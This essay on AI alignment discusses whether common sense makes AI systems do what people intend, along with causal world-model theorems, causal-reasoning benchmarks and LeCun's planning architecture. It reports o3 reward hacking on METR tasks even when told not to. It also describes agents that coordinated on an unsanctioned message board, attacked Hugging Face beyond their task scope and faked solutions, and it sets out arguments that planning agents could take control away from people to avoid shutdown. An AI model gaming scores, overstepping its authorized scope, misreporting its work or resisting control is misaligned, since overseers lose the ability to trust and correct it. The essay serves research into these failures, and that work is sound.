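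The nanny's world model may also predict, with 99% confidence, that the drip would horrify the engineers. This prediction makes no difference, because R doesn't take horror into account. A cleverer nanny would predict the horror more accurately and still order the drips. If R subtracted 100 points whenever the engineers were horrified, the drip's expected score would fall from 99 to 0, and the nanny would build hospitals instead.

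Loosemore's argument from error doesn't apply to this nanny. The engineers' protest would be evidence against a belief that they wanted the drip, but the nanny never believed that. Its reward function isn't a belief and can't be false, so even if the nanny doubted all its beliefs, it would have no reason to change its reward function. Loosemore would be right about a machine whose goal was to do what its engineers intended, because their protest would then show that the drip didn't serve that goal.

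Giving a machine that goal is harder than it sounds. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies catastrophic risks from AI, warned in 2011 that a machine told to maximize its programmers' satisfaction might find that rewiring their brains achieves this most fully. Loosemore replies that if the machine has to check with the programmers before acting, it would have to ask them about the rewiring too. This is a good reply if checking first is a rule that no number of points can outweigh. But the programmers still have to write that rule correctly, and Yudkowsky argued that they can get this wrong too.

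Bensinger added that programmers have to specify the machine's goals before it can understand what they mean, and that by the time it can, it will have no motive to correct those goals. Language models have weakened this part of his case. Developers train them first to predict text and then to follow instructions, by which point the models already represent much of what people mean. Developers can therefore reward a model for doing what the user intended without defining "intended" in code. Only experiments can show whether the model learns to do what the user intended or just what earns the reward.

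### Models that can tell they are cheating

Much of the evidence favours Loosemore. Language models can explain what a request means, and they usually act on that meaning. Byrnes thinks they act this way because they learned by imitating people. METR, an organization that tests the abilities of AI systems, looked for misbehaviour in one model's runs on a large set of programming tasks. It detected misbehaviour in only 0.7% of the runs, though it may have missed some cases.

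The model was OpenAI's o3, and the misbehaviour was *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task properly. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a case in which o3 had to write a fast program and wrote one that skipped the work, so it appeared to run almost infinitely fast. On a second set of tasks, which were about AI research and let o3 see the whole scoring program, it reward hacked in about 30% of runs, more than 43 times the rate on the first set. It eventually cheated in every run of one of these tasks.

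Earlier programs also exploited their scoring, but METR thinks ignorance could explain it. A program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, for example, had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game were or how people meant it to be played. That explanation doesn't work for o3, which answered "no" all ten times METR asked whether its plan for the fake fast program followed the user's intention. On some other tasks it reliably answered "yes", so part of the cheating may have been honest misunderstanding.

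A model that answers "no" afterwards may not have recognized the problem while it was planning, just as a student may realize that copying an essay was cheating only when the teacher asks. OpenAI searched a sample of METR's past exchanges with o3, including the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers, and gave METR the most suspicious cases. In these, o3 had already set out the cheat in its reasoning, so it didn't cheat by accident. But planning a shortcut isn't quite the same as recognizing that the user would object to it.

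Telling o3 not to cheat hardly helped when METR ran one task 20 times with each of several prompts. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reprints some of the results. With the ordinary prompt, o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs. When METR asked it to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended, the figure was 95%. The difference is just three runs and could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the request worked. When the prompt said that the work would help scientists and have real-world consequences, o3 still cheated in 70% of runs.

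METR cautions that the model may have treated the tasks as games in which unconventional solutions are fair, and that it could probably tell the story about the scientists was contrived. METR knows of only one human tester who cheated in the same way, even though it paid testers more for better scores. That comparison is imperfect, though, because people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

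The word "caring" doesn't imply that o3 has feelings. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a high score, and METR infers that cheating sometimes earned one during training. A model trained this way can represent the user's intention accurately and still have learned behaviour that goes against it. Loosemore's theory predicts that an intelligent machine would notice such a conflict and correct it. o3 could identify the conflict when METR asked, but it still cheated. It also isn't the kind of logic-based machine that Loosemore expected to have this problem. However, its cheating was easy to spot and did little harm, so it is a much milder case than the nanny with her drips.

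### The Hugging Face incident

In a more serious case in July 2026, some of the agents that OpenAI was running through ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, attacked Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR sent Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt to OpenAI to investigate. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents ran on several models. Fortune (2026) names GPT-5.6 Sol as one of those involved and says an unreleased model, which OpenAI has since deactivated, also played a key role.

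Wijk and colleagues report that the agents joined the attack even though they recognized that it was outside the scope of their tasks. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they were looking for another way to get a passing score. They seem to have joined the attack mainly to find out how the scoring program worked. The agents also expected this program to check that they had solved each task in the intended way, a check that OpenAI had apparently never built. They therefore put a great deal of effort into faking a solution, using what they knew about how an honest one would look.

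This account of their motives is provisional because the investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises, had more than a thousand very long transcripts to review, and left much of the analysis to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable".

Schneier on Security describes two kinds of bad genie. One misreads the request, and buys a coffee plantation for someone who wanted a cup of coffee. The other does what the user asked but disregards everything else, for example by breaking into an airline's database to book a seat on a full flight. Common sense would fix the first kind, but the second may already have plenty of it, and the Hugging Face agents were much closer to the second. According to the essay, no major benchmark measures whether AI systems do what people mean. It proposes a "Genie coefficient" based on tests that would include some tasks with no honest solution, as ExploitGym did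 by accident.

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its vice-president for research, Amelia Glaese, said that the company had taken care "to teach Astra to stay in bounds of what the user intended", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). By OpenAI's own assessment, Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope. OpenAI wouldn't have needed to teach this separately if following instructions came automatically with understanding them.

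METR warns that penalizing a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating may teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses, and suggests fixing the scoring flaw that allows the cheating instead. More common sense could make such cheating harder to detect, because a model that understands people better can also better predict what they will fail to notice.

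## Two theorems about causal models in capable agents

A machine that learns by imitation can learn what people do without learning why. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. A network learns to drive from recordings of a human driver, which show a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, so it drives badly on the road.

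Some invented numbers show how this happens. Suppose the driver brakes in 10% of the recorded moments, and each spell of braking lasts ten moments on average. The light shows whether the driver was braking a moment ago. If it is on, the driver is usually still braking:

P(brake | light on) = 0.9

A learner that copies the light is right 98% of the time. It is wrong only at the first moment of each spell of braking and the first moment after it ends. It would look like an excellent driver in tests on fresh recordings, but it fails to start braking when a pedestrian has stepped into the road. Once the learner is driving, its own actions control the light. It starts with the light off, so it doesn't brake, which keeps the light off, and it never brakes.

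Now suppose that a mechanic switches the light on by hand while the human is driving. The driver takes no notice and brakes as often as usual:

P(brake | do(light = on)) = 0.1

The learner has mistaken the first probability for the second. It is the barometer problem again.

The same team deliberately produced the effect by adding the player's previous move to what a learner could see. In the video game Pong, for example, the move appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. The learner that saw the number predicted the expert's moves better on unseen recordings but scored worse when it played. The team also cites a driving-simulator experiment in which a learner given the car's recent path predicted the human's driving better than one without it, but drove about half as far and had about twice as many collisions on average. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation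 Histories* (2020) objects that the tests by de Haan and colleagues used simplified settings with a planted clue, but considers learners' tendency to copy their own last action widespread.

The proposed remedy is to let the learner intervene. It trains on every possible guess about which inputs matter, then tests the guesses by driving, or asks the expert what to do in situations where the guesses imply different actions. A learner that found the right guess would have a small causal model of the driver. But perhaps a large enough network could avoid such mistakes without any causal model.

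### Robust agents

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that any agent that copes with a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of it. The theorem applies to agents of any design because it concerns only what the agent does.

The *decision task* can take place in the village from the barometer example, where air pressure drives both the barometer and the storms. Each morning an agent decides whether to close the shutters. If it closes them, it loses 4 points. If it leaves them open, it loses 10 points when there is a storm and nothing otherwise. The agent should therefore close them whenever the chance of a storm is above 0.4.

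A *shift* is a change to how the environment works, such as somebody pushing the needle down, holding the pressure low or preventing the storm. In the theorem, a shift sets a variable to a fixed value or changes it by a rule that ignores the other variables, such as adding 5 to every reading. Shifts can be mixed, so that one happens with probability q and another otherwise. The agent is told which shift has happened but can't practise in the changed environment. Richens and Everitt compare the agent to a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all had a certain treatment. The doctor has to work out how the treatment affects diseases and symptoms without experimenting on anyone.

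*Regret* is how far the agent's expected score falls below that of the best possible policy. For example, an agent might believe that the barometer causes storms. When somebody pushes the needle down, the agent puts the chance of a storm at 0.8 and closes the shutters, which loses 4 points. The true chance is still 0.31, so leaving the shutters open would have lost only 3.1 points on average. The agent's regret under this shift is 0.9 points.

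The theorem assumes that regret never exceeds some bound δ:

score(agent, σ) ≥ score(best policy, σ) − δ, for every shift σ

If δ is zero, the agent's choices determine the causal graph and all its probabilities for every variable that influences the score. If δ is small, they determine an approximate model, whose error grows in proportion to δ. Conversely, anyone with an accurate causal model can use it to find a policy with low regret under every shift.

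### How the proof works

The proof treats the agent as a sealed box and asks what it would do under different mixtures. Suppose that with probability q somebody holds the pressure low, and otherwise somebody prevents the storm. When q is 0 the agent leaves the shutters open, and when q is 1 it closes them. It changes its mind at the point where the two choices are equally good:

10 × q × P(storm | do(pressure = low)) = 4

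If a perfect agent switches at q = 0.5, the unknown probability must be 0.8. For shifts that leave a storm unlikely, the second part of the mixture has to be a guaranteed storm, but the arithmetic is similar. Four such experiments give the following results.

| Shift, with probability q | Otherwise | Agent switches at | Chance of a storm under the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure held low | No storm | q = 0.50 | 0.80 |
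| Pressure held high | Storm | q = 0.67 | 0.10 |
| Needle pushed to "low" | Storm | q = 0.87 | 0.31 |
| Needle pushed to "fair" | Storm | q = 0.87 | 0.31 |

The first two rows differ, so pressure influences storms, but the last two are the same, so the needle doesn't influence them. For larger problems, the proof works backwards from the variables that directly affect the score to their causes, then to the causes of those.

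An imperfect agent's behaviour gives less precise estimates. An agent that can fall half a point short of optimal might switch anywhere between q = 0.44 and q = 0.56 in the first experiment, which puts the chance of a storm between 0.71 and 0.91. An influence too weak to detect at this precision would be missing from the recovered graph.

### What the theorem assumes

The agent has to cope with shifts in every relevant variable and with every mixture of those shifts, which no person or machine does. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer shifts to reveal part of the causal model, but they don't prove it.

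The theorem also assumes that the decision doesn't affect the environment. Closing shutters doesn't change the weather, but most of what a robot or a driver does changes what happens next. Judging by its title, a follow-up cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) extends the result to such cases. The best choice must also depend on the state of the world, since an agent whose shutters cost nothing to close could always keep them closed without learning anything. The theorem allows rare exceptions, such as a variable that changes how widely outcomes vary but not their average.

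One could object that the assumption nearly contains the conclusion, because an agent that responds correctly to every intervention has already answered many causal questions. Richens and Everitt reply that a single choice reveals a surprising amount, since the agent only opens or closes the shutters, yet an observer can recover relations among variables that the agent can't see. This is an advance on the "good regulator theorem" of 1970, which people often cite for the claim that a good controller must model what it controls. A controller that did the same thing in every situation could satisfy the older theorem.

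The objection does show that the agent "has learned" a causal model only in a weak sense. The theorem establishes that someone could calculate the model from the agent's responses, but the agent itself might be an enormous table with one entry per shift and no part that anybody would call a graph.

### General agents

A second theorem involves a variety of goals instead of changes in the environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that can see the whole state of its environment. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another is fixed. These probabilities make up the world model that the theorem shows the agent has.

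A goal is a sequence of things to bring about in order, or a choice between such sequences. The paper's example is a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer. An agent counts as competent if, on every goal with up to n steps, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. Here δ is a failure rate, not a number of points.

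An observer can extract the world model by making the agent choose between goals. For example, a robot might face a sticking door that opens on 70% of pushes. The observer offers it two goals, each of which involves pushing the door 20 times. The robot achieves the first if the door opens more than r times and the second if the door opens at most r times, and it must commit to one goal with its first move. With r = 13, the first goal has a 61% chance of success, so a good robot chooses it. With r = 14, the chance falls to 42%, and the robot switches to the second. The observer can infer from the switch that the door opens on about 14 pushes in 20, without looking inside the robot or watching it push a door. Repeating this for each state, action and result gives the whole world model.

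The error of each estimate has an upper limit:

|estimate − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the door, P is 0.7. If δ is 0.1, the limit is 0.68 for goals of two steps, which is too loose to be useful, but it falls to 0.07 for goals of 101 steps. Even a robot that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one must have an accurate model if it does so on long enough goals.

The limit is much less reassuring for rare events. Suppose one push in a thousand starts a fire. With goals of 101 steps and the same δ, the error could be as large as 0.0047, nearly five times the probability of a fire. The robot could be competent by this definition without having learned that a push can start a fire, yet an overseer would most want to find rare disasters in its model.

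The theorem doesn't apply to agents that care only about the very next state. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work but not how likely, so its choices don't reveal the probabilities. Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of their method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents they trained failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The recovered models still had low average error, and the error shrank as the agents mastered longer goals. It is an open question whether this would work in an environment as complicated as a kitchen. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see everything.

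A world model of this kind records the effects of the agent's own actions, which is causal knowledge of a sort, but it needn't be a full causal model. An agent can plan by predicting tomorrow's pressure and tomorrow's barometer reading together, without knowing which causes the other. Its predictions would fail only if somebody moved the needle by hand. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with changed environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals.

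### What the theorems do to the argument

Suppose that a brain-inspired agent and an agent built on a language model both manage the village's shutters with low regret under every shift. The first theorem implies that both have a causal model, so having one is no reason to prefer the brain-inspired agent. Advocates of explicit causal models are right that a robust agent needs causal knowledge, but the proof means that this knowledge does much less to distinguish the designs they favor from others.

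They have two replies. The first is that an explicit design might learn its causal model sooner or from less data. Richens and colleagues argue something similar, that if an agent can't avoid learning a world model, designers might as well work on that model directly. The theorems don't cover how fast any design learns, so whether explicit designs learn faster has to be tested by experiment. The second reply is that explicit models are easier to read. This is the hope behind Schema Networks, a game-playing system that learns rules of cause and effect, and behind the causal theories in Bengio's Scientist AI.

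The theorems don't give defenders of language models much support either, because nobody has shown that today's models meet the conditions. "World model" is also a loose term. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use it for anything from video generators to learned simulators, and that even a policy for choosing actions can count as containing one. With a definition that broad, the claim that language models have world models is easy to defend but not very informative.

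The theorems offer almost no support for the values claim, because a getaway driver needs as good a causal model of brakes as an ambulance driver does. The extraction method also assumes that the agent pursues whatever goal the observer gives it. An agent pursuing a different goal, as o3 did when it gamed METR's scoring, might place its bets to suit that goal, and the observer would recover the wrong model.

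### Why a learned model can be unreadable

Richens and Everitt are hopeful about transparency, writing that from a capable and robust enough controller "we can always extract an interpretable causal model" of the system it controls. But in their proof, the person extracting the model supplies the list of variables. In the village example, the readable names came from whoever divided the weather into pressure, reading and storm before the first bet.

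A network that learns from pixels or text has to form its own variables. *Causal representation learning* is the attempt to make a network find the variables that generate its data and the causal relations among them. Its *identifiability* problem is that many different sets of variables can fit the same data equally well.

Imagine a network that watches a room lit by two lamps, A and B. Their brightness varies independently, and each follows a bell curve of the same width around its average. The network can reconstruct every image from two internal numbers, one for each lamp, measured from the average. It can do equally well with a different pair:

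t = (A + B) / √2 and d = (A − B) / √2

These two numbers also vary independently and follow the same bell curves, so nothing in the images favours one pair over the other, however many images there are. An engineer who opened the second network would find no single number for either lamp. The engineer could probably guess the formula and undo it for two lamps, but that would be far harder with thousands of variables mixed in more complicated ways. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves the general result that no method can reliably use unlabelled examples to separate the underlying factors without built-in assumptions about the model and the data.

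Interventions help here, as they did with the brake light. Turning up lamp A by one unit changes one number in the first network, but in the second it changes both t and d by 0.71 each. A learner that knew somebody had touched only one lamp could reject the second pair. *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning* (2023) explains that an intervention disturbs only the mechanism it targets, which gives the learner the kind of variation it needs. But most of the text and images that networks learn from don't include a record of what somebody changed.

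Even a successful method typically recovers the variables only up to order and scale. The engineer gets the right quantities without names or units, so the recovered variables have none of the names that McDermott wanted to strip out of AI programs. Recovering the right quantities also doesn't guarantee a usable causal model. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) constructs a case in which the usual conditions determine a causal model that still incorrectly predicts the effects of interventions.

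However, people can sometimes read a learned model. Richens and Everitt describe a network that was trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello but contained a representation of the board. When researchers altered this representation, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even for positions unlike any in its training. But the researchers already knew that there was a board and what its squares were, and nobody has a comparable list of the variables that matter in an office or a hospital.

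### Parrots and benchmarks

Language models have a source of causal knowledge that the brake-light learner lacked. People run experiments and write down the results, so a model can learn from text that barometers don't cause storms. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (Roy and Parbhoo, 2026) summarizes a 2023 argument by Zečević and colleagues that language models are "causal parrots", which only repeat causal facts from their training data and don't work anything out. A good deal of human causal knowledge is second-hand too. But a model that only repeats causal facts will get stuck on a case that nobody has written about, and researchers have built tests around such cases.

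CLadder, also from 2023, consists of about 10,000 yes-or-no questions on three levels. The lowest level covers what one observation suggests about another, the next covers what an intervention would do, and the highest covers what would have happened if things had been different. Some questions use made-up words or contradict everyday knowledge. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that each question supplies the causal graph and all the numbers, so CLadder tests calculation rather than knowledge of the world. According to *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), GPT-3.5 got 52% right in early tests and GPT-4 got 62%, while guessing would have scored 50%. A prompt that led GPT-4 through the steps of causal inference raised its score to 83% on the lowest level but only to 68% on questions about interventions.

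Corr2Cause tests whether models can infer causes from a list of correlations. Suppose that A and C are correlated, B and C are correlated, A and B are not, and there are no hidden causes. Then A and B must both cause C, because if C were their common cause or a link in a chain between them, A and B would be correlated too. Roy and Parbhoo report that seventeen language models did little better than chance, and that GPT-4 scored 29 out of 100 on a measure that combines the share of a model's positive answers that are correct with the share of true causal claims it identifies. A much smaller model scored 92 after training on examples. When researchers renamed the variables, which does not change the logic, the scores of models trained this way collapsed, because the models had learned something about how the questions were written.

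Newer models have surpassed these scores. *CRAwDAD* (2025) tested models that reason step by step before they answer on 100 CLadder questions, and three of them got between 89% and 92% right. Current models of this kind regularly score above 90%. Language models seemed to have learned to reason about causes instead of repeating what they had read.

Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) have cast serious doubt on that conclusion in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*. They found that CLadder's computer-generated questions contain clues to their answers. Many of the questions about interventions give two probabilities and ask whether an action would make an outcome more likely, and checking which probability is larger gets nearly all of these right. A model could therefore score well on them while making the brake-light learner's mistake. If it used the same shortcut on the barometer, it would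 answer that pushing the needle down brings on storms.

A random forest, a simple statistical method that does no causal reasoning, scored 87% after training on superficial features of the questions. Small language models that started near chance scored above 94% after training on 16,000 examples. Clarke and colleagues also removed the description of the causal graph and the background conditions. The questions have no definite answer without this information, but the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

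They think the most likely explanation is that the leading models' training data included CLadder questions, and the models learned the clues. They can't confirm this because the companies don't publish their training data. Some models may also have guessed the missing graph from the story, which would be a legitimate use of causal knowledge, though it wouldn't work for questions made of invented words. Models that did well on CLadder did no better than chance on CounterBench, a newer test with similar questions, and that result is harder to dismiss.

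Other tests support this. *CausalFlip* (2026) warns that models can do well on older reasoning tests by following associations between words, and pairs its causal questions with versions that have the opposite structure. *METER* (2026) reports that irrelevant details distract models when they look for causes in a passage, and that on harder questions their answers stop being faithful to the passage.

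Some sceptics think language models can't do this kind of reasoning even in principle. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) argues that predicting words in order is different from breaking a situation down into causes and effects. That is true of the training task, but it doesn't show what a model learns from that task, and in both theorems the only test of an agent is its behaviour.

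CLadder and its successors test whether a model can reason about causes in words, whereas the theorems concern what an agent does when its surroundings change. A good mechanic might fail CLadder and still know that replacing the dashboard bulb won't fix a car's brakes. To find out whether a language model has the mechanic's kind of knowledge, researchers would have to let it act in an environment, change that environment in ways the model hadn't met before, and measure its regret.

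## LeCun's planner with a separate world model and cost function

Yann LeCun doubts that a machine can learn from text what the mechanic knows. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) argues that people get much of their common sense from dealing with the physical world and never write it down. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, and mostly avoids fatal mistakes, because years of watching things move have taught them what happens to a car that takes a bend too fast. A self-driving system may need thousands of trials to learn this. LeCun therefore wants machines to first learn a world model, largely by watching video, and then plan with it. His paper, written while he worked at Meta, proposes a design for such a machine but doesn't report building one.

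### The six modules

Suppose a household robot is carrying a pan of hot soup from the stove to the table while a toddler plays on the floor. Its *perception module* estimates the current state of the kitchen from camera images, including where the pan, the table and the child are. Its *world model* predicts the results of possible actions and fills in what the cameras missed.

The *cost module* gives every state, real or imagined, a single number that LeCun describes as the agent's level of "discomfort". Part of this number is the *intrinsic cost*, which engineers write and training can't change. It might include low battery charge, excessive force on a joint, or the pain of nearby humans. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* also lists violations of hard-coded rules of behaviour. The rest comes from the *critic*, a network that learns to predict future intrinsic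 cost. For example, after a few spills, the critic might give a high cost to a tilting pan before any soup spills.

The *actor* proposes sequences of actions and searches for the one with the lowest predicted cost. The *short-term memory* stores states and the costs that followed them, which the critic uses for training. The *configurator* prepares the other modules for the task at hand, for instance by making perception attend to obstacles. It is also supposed to break a long task into subgoals, but LeCun leaves open how it would learn to do this and calls it the "most mysterious" part of the design.

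LeCun likens most of these modules to parts of the brain, for example the memory to the hippocampus and the intrinsic cost to the amygdala. He calls the parallels speculative. The design is brain-inspired mainly in its overall structure and its built-in drives.

### Choosing the cheapest plan

Let s[t] be the state at step t and a[t] the robot's action. The world model predicts each state from the one before:

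s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t])

The actor then looks for the actions that make the total predicted cost as small as possible:

best plan = argmin Σ C(s[t]), summed over t = 1, …, T

Each state's cost is itself a weighted sum:

C(s) = Σ uᵢ ICᵢ(s) + Σ vⱼ TCⱼ(s)

The IC terms are the intrinsic costs, the TC terms come from the critic, and the configurator sets the weights u and v. A guardrail is another intrinsic term that adds a large cost to states the engineers want the robot to avoid. Minimizing a cost is the same as maximizing a reward with the opposite sign, so this is the nanny's formula with a sum over time.

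Suppose the cost function adds 1 point for every second the soup is off the table, and a guardrail adds 50 points if the hot pan comes within half a metre of a child. The direct route takes 4 seconds but passes right beside the toddler, while the route around the counter takes 10 seconds.

| | Direct route | Around the counter |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of time | 4 | 10 |
| Guardrail, if the child stays put | 50 | 0 |
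| Total if the model predicts that the child stays | 54 | 10 |
| Total if the model predicts that the child leaves | 4 | 10 |

If the world model correctly predicts that the child will stay, the robot goes around the counter. But if it wrongly predicts that the child will crawl away in time, the robot takes the direct route and carries hot soup past the child. The guardrail is still active, but it applies to predicted states, and the child isn't near the pan in any of them.

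A better robot would allow for both possibilities. If it assigns a probability p to the child staying, the direct route has an average cost of 4 + 50p, which is less than the detour's cost of 10 whenever p is below 0.12. Raising the penalty to 500 points lowers that threshold to 0.012. The robot would then take more detours, but it would still choose the wrong route if its estimate of p were far enough off. LeCun suggests penalizing both the average cost and uncertainty about the cost. Bengio's Scientist AI, the next case, bases its guardrail directly on the probability of harm.

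Replanning also gives some protection, because the robot carries out only the first action or two of its plan before looking again and making a new one. If the child hasn't moved after two seconds, the robot can still stop. This works when there is time to correct the mistake and the cameras can see the child.

The robot has less protection when it acts by reflex. Planning is slow, so LeCun's system trains a second network to copy its planned actions. This network responds to the current state without using the world model or the cost, so the guardrail affects its reflexes only through the plans it learned to copy. If none of those plans involved a child on the floor, the robot is in much the same position as the network that learned to drive by imitation.

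### Predicting without pixels

The world model is the hardest part to build. LeCun argues that predicting every pixel of a video is practically impossible because nobody can forecast each ripple on a pond or each leaf in the wind. He instead proposes the *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA), which predicts a summary of what comes next.

In one of his examples, a video clip x shows a car approaching a fork in the road, and a clip y shows it a few seconds later. One network, called an encoder, turns x into a list of numbers, sx. Another turns y into a list, sy. A third network predicts sy from sx, with help from an extra variable z that stands for whatever the first clip can't reveal, in this case whether the car will turn left or right. Training reduces the prediction error:

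error = D(sy, Pred(sx, z))

Here D measures the distance between two lists. Because the model doesn't have to reconstruct the video, the encoders can keep the car's position and speed and leave out the trees beside the road.

But if both encoders gave the same list for every clip, the error would be zero and the network would have learned nothing. VICReg, one method of preventing this, requires each number to vary enough from clip to clip and discourages the numbers from correlating with one another. Training must also limit how much information z carries, because otherwise z could contain the whole answer and the predictor could ignore the first clip.

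LeCun wants to stack these networks. A lower network might predict the next few seconds of a drive in detail, while a higher one predicts only that the car will reach the station in about twenty minutes. The higher network would plan the journey as a series of conditions for the lower one to meet, such as leaving the house and then reaching the car.

Training requires only that the numbers be informative, fairly independent and easy to predict, not that they represent things such as cars, stations or children. In the room with two lamps, the mixtures t and d would meet these requirements as well as the brightness of each lamp would, and neither pair would come with names.

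This is a problem for the guardrail, which has to compute from those numbers whether a child is within half a metre of the pan. As a partial remedy, LeCun suggests attaching small extra networks, called prediction heads, and training them to predict variables that engineers know to be relevant. One head could predict the distance to the nearest child, if engineers had anticipated the need and supplied training examples labelled with that distance.

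### How much easier to read?

LeCun's case for safety rests on the intrinsic cost, the part of the cost function that engineers write to define the agent's basic drives. The agent chooses its plans by their cost. LeCun insists that neither learning nor outside modification should be able to change the intrinsic cost. He also wants to limit how far the configurator can adjust it, so that the guardrails stay predictable. A language model like o3, by contrast, has no separate cost function to inspect or edit.

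Vendrov (2022) concluded in the LessWrong essay *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* that this design would make interpretability "much easier". The agent plans explicitly, using a world model that only makes predictions. If people can decode the model's states, they can see what the agent intends to do and block any plan that leads to a catastrophe before the agent acts on it.

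Vendrov saw that this might not last. A powerful enough agent could learn how the checks work and avoid them. The modules might also fail to keep to their separate jobs, especially if engineers train them together. LeCun makes all of them differentiable, so training can trace the cost back through the world model and adjust its weights. Adjusting them to lower the predicted cost would favour the mistaken prediction that the toddler will crawl away, because that prediction cuts the cost of the direct route from 54 points to 4. Engineers could prevent this by training the world model only on whether its predictions come true.

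Vendrov also expected most of the agent's important behaviour to emerge from the interaction of its parts, so people would have to discover it by testing, as they do with self-driving cars. He borrowed a rule of thumb from computer engineering that every extra nine of reliability costs ten times as much. By that rule, going from 99% to 99.99% reliability would multiply the cost of safety by a hundred, so a company that stopped at 99% would have a considerable advantage.

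Steven Byrnes replied under Vendrov's essay that interpretability seems "extraordinarily hard if not impossible in this approach" but would be even worse in others. Both still think that the separation helps. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2023) is mainly about the agent's motives, but Byrnes explains in the discussion below it why the separation matters. Engineers would know where the world model and the critic are stored, what each one does and how training updates it, even if each consists of a trillion numbers that nobody can read. When a reader objected that these labels can be misleading, Byrnes answered that he could call the reward function "function #5829" and still describe step by step how the system would go wrong. His argument passes McDermott's test because it depends on what the function does,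 not on its name.

In the soup robot's case, an investigator could see from the records that the robot took the direct route because the predicted cost was 4, and that the guardrail added nothing to that cost. That narrows the fault down to the prediction or to how the guardrail evaluated it. But explaining why the world model predicted that the child would move would be as hard as explaining a prediction from any other large network, and Vendrov's check on plans would have to detect a catastrophe from a list of unlabelled numbers.

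### What should the intrinsic cost say?

Even a readable cost function can contain the wrong costs. Byrnes points out that LeCun's paper offers only a few phrases on what the intrinsic cost might include, and argues that an agent built from those suggestions would probably disregard human welfare and try to escape human control.

Hunger in a robot might be a cost for low battery charge. A robot that plans ten seconds ahead will go to its charger, but one that plans months ahead might notice that people could decide not to recharge it, and could reduce its expected cost by taking that decision away from them. Pain and curiosity can lead to similar plans. Safety researchers call this *instrumental convergence*, because agents with very different goals can all benefit from gaining resources and staying switched on. Removing hunger, pain and curiosity wouldn't solve the problem. Curiosity may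 be necessary for learning, and an agent that only wanted to design a better solar cell could also find it useful to have more control.

The argument is much stronger for an agent with long plans than for the soup robot. Vendrov mentions limiting how far ahead a system plans as one safety measure. This offers less protection than it seems to, because the critic estimates costs that come after the plan ends.

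LeCun also suggests social drives, such as enjoying human company and praise and finding human pain unpleasant. Byrnes tries to work out how engineers would build them. Workers could watch video from the robot's cameras and score each frame for signs of joy, praise and pain. Engineers would train a network to predict those scores, then freeze it and make it part of the intrinsic cost. The resulting agent might give excellent scores to people strapped into beds on a heroin drip who keep thanking it. This failure is similar to Loosemore's example of a nanny AI that puts people on a dopamine drip.

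Better labels would deal with that example, but Byrnes expects others, because the scoring network will meet situations unlike any that the workers saw. The critic has the same weakness when it estimates the cost of an unfamiliar plan. The search for a cheap plan makes matters worse, since it tends to find whatever mistakes there are. Suppose that one plan in a thousand is harmful but gets the lowest possible cost by mistake. Somebody choosing at random would hardly ever pick it. A planner that compares a thousand such plans at random has a

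1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

chance of finding at least one, and will then prefer it to any plan with a higher cost. A planner that compares ten thousand is almost certain to find one.

Freezing the intrinsic cost causes another problem. Byrnes asks how a fixed function can keep reading a world model that is still learning. For example, a guardrail might raise the cost when lamp A is one unit brighter than average, reading this from the first number in the network's state. If further training makes that number represent t, the mixture of both lamps, it will be 0 whenever A is one unit above average and B is one unit below, and the unchanged guardrail won't raise the cost.

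One reader of Byrnes's essay proposed keeping the upper levels of the world model almost unchanged for up to five years, so that safety checks and the public could keep up, and training separate networks to translate the model's states into text. Slow updates would prevent sudden changes in meaning, but also much of the learning that LeCun wants. The translators would need checking too, as GPT-3's translations into Cyc's language did. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023) similarly accepts that the design needs changes to meet Byrnes's objections.

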